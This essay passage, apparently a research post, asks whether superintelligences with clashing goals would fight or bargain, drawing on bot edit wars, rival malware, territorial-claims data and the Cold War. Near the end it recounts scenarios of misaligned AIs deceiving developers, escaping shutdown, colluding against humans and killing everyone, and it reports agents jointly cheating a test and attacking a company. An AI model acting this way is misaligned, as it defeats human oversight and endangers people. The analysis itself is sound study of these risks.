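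Geiger and Halfaker estimate that at most 4 per cent of the reverts in articles were real conflicts, and probably about 0.5 per cent (3,007 of 561,936). Their method relies on edit descriptions that developers write in advance, and a faulty bot may not be doing what its description says. One bot deleted parts of references in edits labelled as rescuing sources. However, the researchers checked random samples, and their upper estimate allows for all the reverts they couldn't classify. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves believed that the conflict they had observed ended after the central database took over the links between languages.

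### Undoing another bot's work without seeing a threat

The real conflicts are more useful for testing the argument from incompatible goals, because in these cases the bots' instructions did clash.

| Bots | What clashed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Mathbot wrote links in a longer form, which FrescoBot shortened | A developer fixed it after more than two years |
| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | A bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT restored | CyberBot II's developer switched it off and repaired it |
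| RussBot and Cydebot | An administrator gave Cydebot a new category name but left the old instruction for RussBot in place | RussBot's developer removed the old instruction |
| Mathbot and several link-fixing bots | Mathbot's index included kinds of links that Wikipedia's guidelines discourage | Volunteers agreed to keep two separate sets of lists |

The Wikipedia bots AnomieBOT and CyberBot II reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times in four days on a single article. Neither had any estimate of what the other could do to it, so neither perceived a threat. FrescoBot, another Wikipedia bot, would shorten a link whether a bot or a person had typed it.

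Mathbot and FrescoBot therefore reached the first two steps of the argument for war but not the third. Their instructions were incompatible, and whenever one succeeded, the other's work was lost. For more than two years, each just repeated its edit. Neither bot could have attacked the other, so this doesn't show restraint. But it does show that repeatedly undoing another agent's work is poor evidence of hostility. Two superintelligences that had to guess each other's intentions could make a dangerous mistake if they took such behavior as hostile.

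The dispute over Mathbot's index was a serious disagreement between people rather than programs. Mathbot's developer found the extra links useful, while other volunteers wanted the bot to follow the guidelines. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, they agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the main lists and keep separate lists for the mathematics volunteers elsewhere on the site. Each side got what mattered most to it, as in the trades between agents with different priorities.

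Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every conflict between bots that Geiger and Halfaker found. They argue that researchers should study a bot and its developer as one unit, because the developer has to answer complaints and fix mistakes. Administrators can also block a bot that misbehaves. Wikipedia is therefore good evidence that clashing programs can coexist under human supervision, but there might be no one with the power to supervise two superintelligences.

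### Malicious programs that remove their rivals

Criminal software is the closest real example of programs eliminating each other. Much of it mines cryptocurrency, meaning it performs calculations that earn digital money. Criminals run it on hijacked computers so that someone else pays for the electricity.

Among the first things malicious cryptocurrency miners do after taking over a machine is look for other miners, shut them down and try to stop them from running again, according to *War of Linux Cryptocurrency Miners*, a report by the security company Trend Micro. Some also shut down legitimate software that uses too much computing power. The sums at stake can be small. Trend Micro traced three samples to accounts that had earned a total of about $777 by September 2020.

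The programs compete so hard because a miner can use all of a processor's capacity. In *A Floating Battleground*, Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues ran mining software on one of their own servers, and processor use rose from an average of 13 per cent to 100 per cent. A second miner could have gained processing time only by taking it from the first. The paper adds that a criminal can profit from even a few hours' use of a machine, which is why groups fight "over every hour of access".

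Suppose a processor provides 100 units and two miners would get 50 each if both ran. If the newcomer can always remove the miner already there, and doing so uses 1 unit, removal leaves the newcomer with 99. Sharing equally would be better for the newcomer only if removal used more than 50 units. The bargaining range for the newcomer's share is 99 to 100 units, so the other miner could keep at most 1. The programs also have no way to propose a division, and a deleted miner can't retaliate.

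The paperclip maximiser and the pencil maximiser can always use more resources, just as the miners can, but they would lose far more in a war, so their bargaining range is 20 units wide instead of 1. Miners usually eliminate their rivals because doing so takes little effort and carries almost no risk for the attacker, which two superintelligences of similar strength couldn't count on.

One program may remove another even when their goals are compatible. A group called Outlaw uses a script that removes its competitors' miners and earlier versions of its own software. The Forum essay about paperclips predicts that an AI and its updated version would be enemies if their goals differed. Outlaw's old and new versions serve the same owners, so removing the old one is just part of installing an update.

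Programs can also be nearly identical and still compete. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how criminal mining groups copy each other's code. One of them, Rocke, began with a copy of another group's software and later fought a group called Pacha for nearly two years in what Unit 42 calls a "crypto war". Sanmillan (2019) reported in *Technical Analysis* that Pacha was putting great effort into disrupting other miners, particularly Rocke's. Pacha and Rocke would have been rivals even if they had run the same program, because each wanted the money paid into its own account. Xqbot and DarknessBot, by contrast, could share a task because it didn't matter which of them updated a page. Whether two agents with the same goal compete therefore depends on whether success by either one counts as success for both.

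Some programs remove rivals even when they don't need the processor. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes a program, identified by researchers in 2026, that spreads between cloud computers, steals passwords and other credentials, and removes the tools of a criminal group called TeamPCP. The security company Deepwatch points out that PCPJack doesn't mine cryptocurrency. Both groups could have held copies of the same passwords, but a password may be worth much less once another thief has used or sold it, and a second intruder might attract attention. Either would give PCPJack's makers a reason to want the machine to themselves.

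### Rivals that rarely meet

Competition between programs can have outcomes other than removal. Mirai took over poorly protected internet-connected devices and joined them into a botnet, a network of machines under one person's control. After its code became public, many variants appeared and competed for the same devices. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) calls this a "king of the hill" contest, but reports that months of measurements found very little overlap between the internet addresses infected by two later variants, Hajime and Mozi.

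Hajime and Mozi infected few of the same devices. They may have been infecting different kinds of devices, in which case they coexisted because they rarely needed the same thing, like an AI that needs iron and one that needs carbon. But it's also possible that whichever program reached a device first kept the other out. The low overlap alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### When the owners can bargain

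ZeuS and SpyEye, two programs that criminals used to steal from bank accounts, show how a conflict between programs can change when people negotiate on their behalf. SpyEye searched each computer for ZeuS and removed it before installing itself. But *SpyEye v. ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* (Krebs on Security, October 2010) reported that ZeuS's developer had given its code to SpyEye's developer, who announced that he had received it for free, would support existing ZeuS customers on the same terms, and would combine the two programs.

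This resembles a value handshake, but ZeuS's author may have been withdrawing from the market, reportedly leaving the business while police were pursuing ZeuS users over thefts of more than $70 million. It is also unclear how far the merger went. Krebs on Security's *Revisiting the SpyEye/ZeuS Merger* (2011) reported that experts were starting to see a hybrid. Softpedia's *ZeuS and SpyEye Never Actually Merged* disputes that there was ever an official merger and suggests that SpyEye's author could have taken what he wanted after the ZeuS code became public. It adds that SpyEye had by then lost the feature that treated ZeuS as a competitor.

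Much of the evidence for the handover comes from forum posts by criminals, who have good reason to mislead the police and each other. But if the reports are roughly right, SpyEye, which could not make such a decision itself, stopped attacking the other program because its author's interests had changed.

### What more capable programs might do differently

Malware detects a rival only because its developers specified what to look for. They decide that the rival is worth removing, and the program carries out the decision without predicting how the rival will respond. The hostility of A. Nobody's AGI hunter also comes from its builders. These cases show that people will build programs to eliminate competitors when doing so is profitable, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI would independently come to see a competitor as a threat.

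Unlike cryptocurrency-mining malware, a superintelligence could foresee a rival's attempt to remove it. It could then bargain with the rival or attack first, and there is no way to tell from Wikipedia's bots or malware which is more likely.

More capable agents have already organised themselves around a common aim. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while trying to cheat the same test, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale when their aims are compatible, but not that they would do so if only one of them could pass the test.

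## Evidence from people and states with irreconcilable claims

Unlike Wikipedia's bots or mining software, people and governments can recognise a rival, guess what it will do next and decide whether to fight. They have also had many disputes in which the two sides wanted things they couldn't both have. If incompatible aims were enough to make rivals attack each other, most of these disputes should have turned violent.

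### How often territorial claims lead to bloodshed

When two governments claim sovereignty over the same land, at least one cannot get everything it wants. The Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) project has tried to list every such claim between states from 1816 to 2001. As Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay explain in *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001*, the project counts a claim only if officials responsible for foreign policy demanded sovereignty over a specific territory. It also records whether the claim led to a militarised dispute, in which a state threatened, displayed or used military force.

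Of the 843 claims, 42 per cent led to at least one militarised dispute, and 28 per cent led to at least one in which people died.

All these claims were incompatible with another state's claim, so incompatibility alone can't explain why only some turned violent. The importance of the territory explains part of the difference. Frederick and colleagues score each claim out of 12, giving each side a point for features such as natural resources, a strategic location, or a religion or ethnicity shared with the inhabitants.

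| Importance of the territory | Claims | Led to a militarised dispute | Led to a dispute with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (8 to 12 points) | 402 | 53% | 40% |
| Moderate (5 to 7 points) | 356 | 35% | 19% |
| Low (1 to 4 points) | 85 | 18% | 7% |

Even in the top row, most claims led to no deaths. But two superintelligences might compete for far more than a province, and the table gives some reason to expect more violence as the stakes rise. That fits the bargaining model, in which the same damage deters war less when the prize is larger.

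These rates could mislead in either direction. A government that thinks a claim is hopeless may never make it, so the true rate of violence among all incompatible wishes is probably lower. Some claims, though, stayed peaceful only because the challenger was too weak to fight, so they are weak evidence about rivals of similar strength. The 843 claims also overlap, because each is between a pair of states and several pairs may dispute the same place, as in the Spratly Islands. The ICOW Project's web page, *The ICOW Territorial Claims Data Set*, gives a provisional count of 372 separate territories.

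By the end of 2001, 736 of the claims had ended and 107 were still open. Counted narrowly, military conquest ended 9 per cent of the 736. The share rose to 25 per cent when Frederick and colleagues included treaties that formalised a result already decided by force, as at Versailles in 1919. Talks between the two governments ended 29 per cent. Mediators, arbitrators, peace conferences and plebiscites together ended about 15 per cent, and challengers dropped another 15 per cent. The rest ended in other ways, for instance when one of the states ceased to exist.

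A state may drop a territorial claim for reasons other than goodwill. Frederick and colleagues report that challengers typically gave up after failing to conquer the territory, after too much time had passed for success to be realistic, or when new leaders reconsidered whether the claim was worth pursuing. Still, about three-fifths of the claims that ended did so through agreement, outside help or abandonment, even counting settlements that ratified a military result as conquests.

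Governments also had a long time to find these solutions. For 191 claims in the Americas and Western Europe, the ICOW Project counts 205 militarised disputes and 1,004 attempts at peaceful settlement over a combined 6,052 years. The average claim lasted about 32 years, with about five attempts to settle it and about one militarised dispute. States could survive a failed negotiation, or even a clash, and try again. Two superintelligences might not get a second attempt if the first surprise attack destroyed one of them.

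As respect for existing borders has grown, new claims have become rarer and far fewer have ended in conquest, although governments seem about as willing as before to use or threaten force over claims they already have. Of the claims that began after 1989, 13 per cent had caused deaths by 2001, compared with 33 per cent of those that began between 1900 and 1945. This is weaker evidence of a change, because the newer claims had had at most 12 years in which to turn violent.

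### Neighbours who could have fought

Most ethnic groups that live side by side do not fight. Fearon and Laitin (2002), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, found that countries with more ethnic or religious diversity were no more likely to suffer significant civil violence than less diverse countries with similar income per person. In a 1996 article, they had estimated that well under 1 per cent of opportunities for ethnic violence in Africa between 1960 and 1979 led to violence.

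The 1996 estimate is so low partly because it counts any pair of neighbouring groups as a potential conflict, whether or not they had anything to fight about. It is good evidence that differences between groups don't usually lead to violence, but much weaker evidence about groups with incompatible aims. The ICOW figures are more useful for studying incompatible aims because they only include cases where two states demanded the same territory.

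Fearon and Laitin give two explanations for the peace. The first is fear of retaliation. When a member of one group robs or attacks a member of another, the victim's group often can't tell which individual was responsible. It may retaliate against anyone from the offender's group, and fear of this can deter people on both sides from such offences. The second is that each group may punish its own offenders, which keeps a private quarrel from spreading. This requires a group to have some control over its members and a reason to care about future dealings with its neighbours.

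Data on armed conflicts can't be used to estimate how often incompatible aims lead to violence. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose records many studies of civil war use, counts a dispute as an armed conflict only if the sides have stated incompatible aims over government or territory, at least one side is a government, and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a year. Its list therefore leaves out disputes that caused fewer deaths or none. The data are better suited to studying which conflicts last longest and which end in a settlement.

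### Land is more dangerous than policy

*Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992* (Vasquez and Henehan, 2001) found that militarised disputes over territory were generally more likely to lead to war than those over a state's policies or its regime. If irreconcilable beliefs were the main cause of war, we might instead expect states to fight most often over how a country should be governed. Neighbours have more territorial disputes and more chances to fight, but Frederick and colleagues cite research suggesting that this doesn't fully explain why territorial disputes are more likely to lead to war.

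The most war-prone human disputes are over territory, which is much like the 100 units that the paperclip maximiser and the pencil maximiser contest. These disputes therefore involve rival goals, which usually leave room for a bargain, so the danger of war must come largely from whatever prevents the bargain.

People also value land for reasons that have little to do with its use. Hensel and Mitchell (2005), in *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, expected claims involving homelands, sacred sites or ethnic ties to be more violent and harder to settle than other claims. They examined 191 territorial claims in the Americas and Western Europe and found that such claims were more likely to lead to militarised disputes and wars. But states were also much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over them, even though these claims had seemed the least negotiable. Perhaps governments put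 more military and diplomatic effort into claims their citizens care about.

### Religious demands in civil wars

A religious demand can be harder to bargain over than a demand for land or money, because believers may think no leader has the right to concede it. In conflicts within states between 1989 and 2003, the two sides were significantly less likely to reach a negotiated settlement if either had made explicit religious demands. Whether they belonged to different religious traditions made no difference to their chances of a settlement.

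These conflicts have come to make up a larger share of civil wars. *Disputes over the Divine* (Svensson and Nilsson 2018) introduced a data set that records the religious identities and demands of the parties to armed conflicts from 1975 to 2015. *What We Know* (Nilsson and Svensson 2018) reports that, among governments and rebel groups fighting each other, the share of pairs in conflict over a religious issue rose from 3 per cent in 1975 to 55 per cent in 2015. Part of the rise came from a fall in the number of other conflicts. Conflicts like the one in Northern Ireland, where the groups had different religions but weren't fighting about religion, became less common.

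Nilsson and Svensson acknowledge that religious demands tend to make wars longer and more intense, but they say nobody knows yet whether such demands can be negotiated. They point to comprehensive peace agreements with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines, which accepted autonomy within the country, and the Islamic Renaissance Party in Tajikistan, which accepted a share of power. Tajikistan's government banned the Islamic Renaissance Party in 2015, long after the party had given up its armed forces. The party's original demands had been negotiable, but once it disarmed it couldn't make the government keep the agreement.

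In *Getting Religion Wrong*, Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024) question the political scientist Monica Toft's claim that religious issues carry an unusually high risk of war. They find a much weaker rise in religious violence since the end of the Cold War than she did, and argue that she misread her own statistical comparison of religious and linguistic divisions. They also find no convincing evidence for the mechanism she favours, outbidding, in which leaders compete for support by making ever stronger religious appeals. Testing for outbidding would require data on individual organisations.

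*Better to Trust in the Lord?* similarly challenges the view that religious disputes between states uniquely resist compromise. It argues that a religious government's preferred way of pursuing a settlement depends on how broad the dispute's religious importance is and how much religious legitimacy the government has at home. If so, two governments with equally religious claims could negotiate quite differently.

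The link between religious demands and failed talks could also have other causes. Governments may refuse to talk to groups they consider terrorists, and no single opponent could grant the demands of a movement that wants to redraw many borders. It is hard to separate the effects of these obstacles from the effect of the demands by comparing wars. Experiments can separate them better because researchers decide which offer each person receives.

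### When a better offer makes people angrier

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, ran such experiments during surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Some participants said their people should never give up a particular claim, however great the benefit. The researchers called these participants moral absolutists and their claims sacred values. The other participants opposed giving up the claim but didn't rule it out in every circumstance.

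Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one of the experiments with settlers, the versions were:

1. Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states.
2. The same deal, but the United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
3. The same deal, but the Palestinians also give up any claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

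The payment made the deal more acceptable to settlers who weren't absolutists, but it increased anger and support for violent opposition among those who were. The same thing happened with Palestinians, including in an experiment where Israel would hypothetically pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years in return for giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. Even an offer of peace and prosperity could have this effect.

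If the Palestinians gave up the right of return, Israel would gain little in practice, since it wasn't going to take in refugees under any version of the deal. Yet this concession softened the absolutists' opposition. Among settlers, concessions of this kind cut the odds of intense support for violence to about a quarter of what they would have been. Among the Palestinian students, they roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. If 40 per cent of the students would otherwise have reacted that way, halving the odds would reduce this to 25 per cent. The participants didn't think the concession made the deal more likely to succeed, so greater confidence in the outcome doesn't seem to explain the change.

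Fearon suggested that one side in a dispute over something indivisible could compensate the other with money, as when France sold Louisiana. These experiments suggest that offering money can backfire when people regard it as an insult. They also suggest that people who say they would never compromise sometimes would. Ghazi Hamad, then a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, told an interviewer in 2006 that if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return.

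Other studies by members of the same team found similar reactions. The University of Michigan's *Religion a potent force for cooperation, conflict, research shows* describes a 2010 study of Iranians who considered their country's right to a nuclear programme sacred. They objected more strongly to giving up the programme when offered economic aid or relief from sanctions than when offered nothing. The evidence would be more convincing if independent researchers had found the same thing. The deals in the 2007 study were also hypothetical, and an angry answer to a survey doesn't show that a leader would walk out of talks.

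A simple maximiser probably wouldn't react like the absolutists. If A would accept 60 units, it would also accept 65, because it cares only about paperclips, not about what an offer implies. An AI could have a goal that made some offers offensive to it, or it could pick up the absolutists' reaction from human writing, as language models seem to have picked up other human attitudes to conflict. But incompatible goals alone wouldn't produce that reaction. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how humans come to reject bargains than about whether all agents with fixed goals must do so.

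### Who makes territory indivisible

In the same survey, 46 per cent of the settlers said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, while the rest didn't rule it out. Since they were all talking about the same land, whether it was indivisible depended on how each person thought about it.

One view is that ethnic and religious attachments make some places indivisible and that leaders can do little about it. Another is that politicians help create the problem through the arguments they use. Leaders usually justify a claim in terms that will win support at home. If they say that a province holds their people's ancestral graves, or that God promised it to them, they may gain an advantage in negotiations. But supporters who accept this reasoning will treat any concession as a betrayal, and opponents may be unable to accept the claim as legitimate without giving up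 their own. Leaders who chose these arguments for short-term gain can then find themselves unable to compromise.

On this view, politicians competing for support turned the division of Ulster into an all-or-nothing question, though it didn't have to become one. In 1998 the Good Friday Agreement left Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority there wanted to stay, allowed its people to be British, Irish or both, and provided for a vote on unification if opinion changed. Unionists and nationalists still disagreed about which state the territory should belong to, but they had a procedure for deciding.

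Neither view is complete, because politicians can't make people care about just any piece of land, and the same attachment can lead to war in one decade and an agreement in another. The political view is somewhat reassuring about superintelligences, since a single AI wouldn't have to satisfy voters or fend off rivals for the leadership. But it could similarly leave itself unable to compromise if it committed to an extreme demand to get a better deal, as in a commitment race.

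### Fighting on when the odds are bad

Sacred values may do more to keep a war going than to start one. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) describes "devoted actors", people who identify so strongly with a group and its ideals that threats and rewards have little effect on them. One example is Britain in May 1940. France was collapsing, the British army was trapped at Dunkirk, and planners hoped to save at most 50,000 men. The War Cabinet considered negotiating with Hitler but decided against it.

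Atran attributes the decision largely to British attachment to liberal values and national identity, though he grants a simpler explanation, that Britain couldn't trust Germany to keep a deal. The Soviet Union is an even weaker example of people refusing a good bargain for the sake of their values. By Atran's own account, Hitler offered the Soviets only enslavement or annihilation, so they had good reason to fight on, however poor their chances.

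His evidence does show how badly governments can misjudge an opponent's determination. An American intelligence chief admitted in 2022 that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight. American officials had made the opposite mistake about the Afghan army, which collapsed in 2021. Underestimating an opponent does more harm when its commitments are fixed, because it won't give way once the fighting starts.

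### Ideology as a source of fear

The idea that agents with opposed goals will see each other as mortal enemies has a close counterpart in the study of great powers. In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics* (2005), the political scientist Mark Haas argued that leaders feel more threatened by a state the more its ideology differs from their own. In his account, leaders worry that the foreign ideology will spread to their own citizens and drive them from power. They also expect ideological opponents to become enemies eventually and tend to misread each other's signals. Haas applied the argument to cases from the French Revolution to the end of the Cold War.

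His thesis concerns the third step of the argument for war, from loss to threat. It predicts alarm, hostile policies and opposing alliances, but a frightened state may still decide that attacking would be a mistake. Research on religious and secular governments has similarly found that pairs of one religious and one secular state are no more likely than other pairs to come into conflict, but their conflicts are more severe. Ideological distance may therefore matter most once two states are in a dispute.

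The Cold War supports part of the thesis. The United States and the Soviet Union each regarded the other's system as a danger to its own and spent enormous sums preparing for war. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev moved Soviet ideology closer to Western liberalism, and American fear fell sharply even though the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons. That drop would be hard to explain if power alone determined how threatened Americans felt.

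But ideology doesn't explain the timing of their hostility well. The two systems were just as incompatible in 1941, yet the United States sent the Soviets food, oil and weapons after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. A common enemy made cooperation worthwhile, and suspicion grew again once Germany had lost. Two years before the invasion, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact despite their hatred of each other's ideology. Hitler's decision to break it shows that such pacts are unsafe, but Stalin had been willing to deal with an ideological enemy while it suited him.

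### Why the Cold War stayed cold

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a declared war against each other. Soviet doctrine originally held that war with the capitalist powers was inevitable. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev announced that it no longer was, although he still expected communism to triumph worldwide. He kept the goal but changed his view of how to reach it, as we'd expect of a rational agent that concludes war has become too destructive.

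The two governments also made deals while their aims remained irreconcilable. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviets removed their missiles from Cuba, and the Americans promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to withdraw their own missiles from Turkey. The following year they set up a direct communications line, and they later signed treaties limiting some of their nuclear weapons. Each government could see that both would lose from a nuclear war while still rejecting the other's ideology.

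The Cold War is a counterexample to the claim that irreconcilable aims must lead to war, but it is only one case and could have ended differently. If the chance of a direct war had been 1 per cent in each of the 44 years from 1947 to 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union would have had a 64 per cent chance of avoiding one for the whole period. At 2 per cent a year, they would still have had a 41 per cent chance. We therefore can't tell from the outcome whether the peace was secure or the two states were fairly lucky.

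During the Cold War, millions of people died in wars in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere in which one or both superpowers fought or supplied the fighters. The superpowers competed violently where this seemed unlikely to threaten their own survival. Nuclear deterrence probably did much to keep them from fighting each other directly.

The 1969 border war between China and the Soviet Union is hard to explain by ideological differences alone, since both governments were communist. Haas's defenders can reply that the two had by then fallen out badly over doctrine. But they also disagreed about their border and about who should lead the communist world, so it's hard to know how much of the hostility came from doctrine. A shared ideological label does little to prevent rivalry when each side wants to lead.

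### Boys at a summer camp

In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues tried to create rivalry among 22 boys, aged about 11, at a camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma. They divided the boys into two groups and had them compete in a tournament that only one group could win. The groups were soon trading insults, burning flags and raiding each other's cabins. Hostility declined after the researchers gave them problems they could solve only together, such as restoring the camp's water supply.

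The Robbers Cave study shows at most that competition can produce hostility in the right conditions, and that a shared need can reduce it. It doesn't prove that competition for a prize creates enemies, though people often use it as proof. It involved only two small groups and had no comparison camp where the boys didn't compete. The researchers posed as camp staff and helped provoke the trouble. In a similar study the year before, the boys stayed on good terms despite such provocation, and Sherif stopped the experiment.

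### How two superintelligences would differ from human rivals

Human enemies share many needs, even if their stated aims are opposed. Soldiers on both sides want to live, and both populations need food and a habitable planet. War therefore harms everyone, and negotiators have something to trade. The paperclip maximiser and the pencil maximiser might share little beyond a use for energy and computers, which they would compete for. A destructive war would still hurt both, but a quick, clean victory would have fewer downsides for the winner.

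People also tire of fighting. France's defeat in 1940 came partly from exhaustion and pessimism left over from the First World War, and many long wars end because one side can no longer persuade its people to continue. A superintelligence wouldn't need to keep up anyone's morale, so it could maintain a claim or keep fighting for as long as it expected to gain by doing so.

Human disputes can also end when leaders die or governments change. New leaders sometimes drop claims that their predecessors would never have abandoned, and later generations may not care about a province their grandparents died for. An AI that protected its goal would have no successors with different priorities. The 15 per cent of territorial claims that challengers dropped may therefore be a poor guide to what a maximiser would do. It might leave a claim alone for a thousand years and return to it as soon as the odds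 improved.

Some differences between superintelligences and humans could make superintelligences less dangerous to each other. They might have no pride or voters to satisfy, and they might settle disputes by offering money or computing power where humans would find such an offer insulting. If they could prove their strength or make binding promises, they could also avoid some of the misjudgements and broken agreements that cause human wars.

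Human groups also depend on one another and can rarely eliminate a rival. A conqueror usually has to live beside the defeated population, or rule it, and often wants its labour and trade. After 1945 the United States helped rebuild Germany and Japan, and both became allies. A paperclip maximiser that defeated a pencil maximiser might have no such use for it. If the paperclip maximiser could run the captured data centres itself, it would gain more by erasing its rival and using everything left to make paperclips.

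## Scenarios and expert judgement

Bots, states and summer-camp boys all differ from superintelligences in important ways, so this section covers what people who have thought about advanced AI expect. Surveys have asked AI researchers when machines will outperform humans and how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but no published survey appears to have asked them what two superintelligences with different goals would do to each other. The available judgements come from a few detailed scenarios and some shorter statements, whose authors expect a deal more often than a war.

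### A deal that needs no trust

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a race between an American AI company and a Chinese one. In both of its endings, the two sides' AIs reach a settlement and design a common successor, Consensus-1.

In the first ending, the American company keeps using an AI that some of its researchers suspect is misaligned, meaning its goals aren't the ones its developers intended. That AI secretly builds Agent-5 to serve its own interests. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned in a somewhat different way, but it and Agent-5 agree to support each other against humans. Each gains more control by telling its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which Consensus-1 will replace them. The governments think Consensus-1 will serve their nations, but it serves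 the two AIs. In 2030 it kills everyone because people are in the way of its factories.

In the second ending, the American company slows down and builds Safer-4, which does serve its human overseers. DeepCent-2 privately admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and asks what Safer-4 will offer. Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 is also willing to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few extra per cent of those resources.

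The AIs settle because neither wants to suffer the losses of a war, which is the reason bargaining theory would give. The explanation of how they could carry out a value handshake without trusting each other is more original. Both sides gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight that 30 per cent of its own chips as well as everything the other side has.

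Suppose the paperclip maximiser A has 60 units of computing power and the pencil maximiser B has 40, and they agree to replace their chips gradually with new ones. If A breaks the agreement when 30 per cent of the chips are new, it has 42 units against 58 for B and the new chips combined. If it does so at 10 per cent, it still leads by 54 to 46, but it would have done better to attack before the replacement began. The new chips would also search for hidden data centres, which makes secret backups less of a problem than in a merger that depends on each side handing everything over.

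All this assumes that A and B can build a successor that reliably keeps to the treaty. *AI 2027* treats this as easy once someone has solved the problem of controlling a superintelligence's goals, which no one has yet done.

### A deal that might not hold

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later scenario written with the AI Futures Project, makes the settlement look much less secure. Agent-4, a misaligned American AI, escapes before its developers can shut it down and allies with Deep-2, a misaligned Chinese AI. They gain influence over the weapons of several countries but estimate only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world. A third AI, Elara-3, faithfully serves the United States. The other two threaten it with conventional and biological weapons, then offer to leave it the Earth if it will share the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of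 space, Agent-4 25 per cent, and Elara-3 keeps 25 per cent for the United States and its allies.

This result is strange if shares follow strength, because Elara-3's side would probably win a war. Two AIs that valued all resources equally and had a 10 per cent chance of winning everything should accept anything above a tenth of space. They get three-quarters because Elara-3 dislikes risk and wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Its concern for people makes it a weaker negotiator, since its opponents can threaten lives they don't value.

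Making enough chips for Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. For the first few months, the AIs rely on mass surveillance and on shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Data centres then gradually reopen, with devices that let auditors confirm that nobody is training AI there. The scenario's author thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war and finds it hard to say which outcome is more likely. They chose the version in which the deal holds, largely because it was easier to model.

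### How little a chosen ending proves

Whoever writes a scenario decides how it ends, so the ending is evidence of what the writer finds plausible, not of what would happen. *AI 2027* bases its first ending on what seemed most plausible and its second on what would most likely leave humans in control, which makes the second even less of a forecast. It compares guessing the strategy of such capable AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and says its writers aren't particularly attached to the story they chose.

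Long scenarios are also less likely than they feel. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has only an 11 per cent chance of happening. Added detail therefore shouldn't make a scenario more convincing. A deal could still be likely, though, because two AIs could reach one by many other routes.

We also shouldn't count the two scenarios as separate opinions, because Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project helped choose the events in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, and its author took the idea of Consensus-1 from the earlier scenario. The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. This might suggest that peace between such AIs requires enforcement, though the author admits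 that it might also reflect a lack of imagination.

### Others who expect AIs to cooperate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who are among the best-known pessimists about AI, worry more about other dangers than about war between AIs. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it a "hard call" whether there will be several AIs of comparable ability, since one might gain a decisive lead. If there are several, they think the AIs might build a single successor, fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition, or agree to respect each other's property.

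Their reasons are mostly the technical ones already discussed, such as AIs reading each other's minds or redesigning themselves to be visibly trustworthy. They accept that this could be a lot of trouble, but think the benefits of reliable agreements would justify it. They give no probabilities. Their main purpose is to show that humans can't count on AIs to keep each other in check.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* likewise rejects the hope that people could stay in control by having superhuman AIs supervise each other. That hope relies on the AIs having no loyalty to one another, but they would have none to humans either, so we can't infer whose side they would take.

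One objection is that two AIs might find it harder to conspire than these writers assume. AIs from different companies wouldn't automatically be able to inspect each other, and each company would have strong reasons to study its own AI closely. This is a good point about AIs that companies still control, but it is less relevant to two superintelligences that have escaped control and can decide for themselves what to reveal.

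### Those who expect fighting or lasting danger

On the other side, A. Nobody makes the firmest prediction, calling war a "near certainty". The Forum essay about paperclips and pencils is harder to count as a forecast because its author doesn't endorse its main assumption.

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* focuses more on the period before any AI has won. A widespread belief that an AI was about to take over the world would itself be an existential risk, because any of several nuclear-armed militaries could start a very destructive war to prevent the takeover. The same reasoning could apply to a second superintelligence that saw the first about to pull ahead. *Welcome New Players* does not estimate how likely such a war would be.

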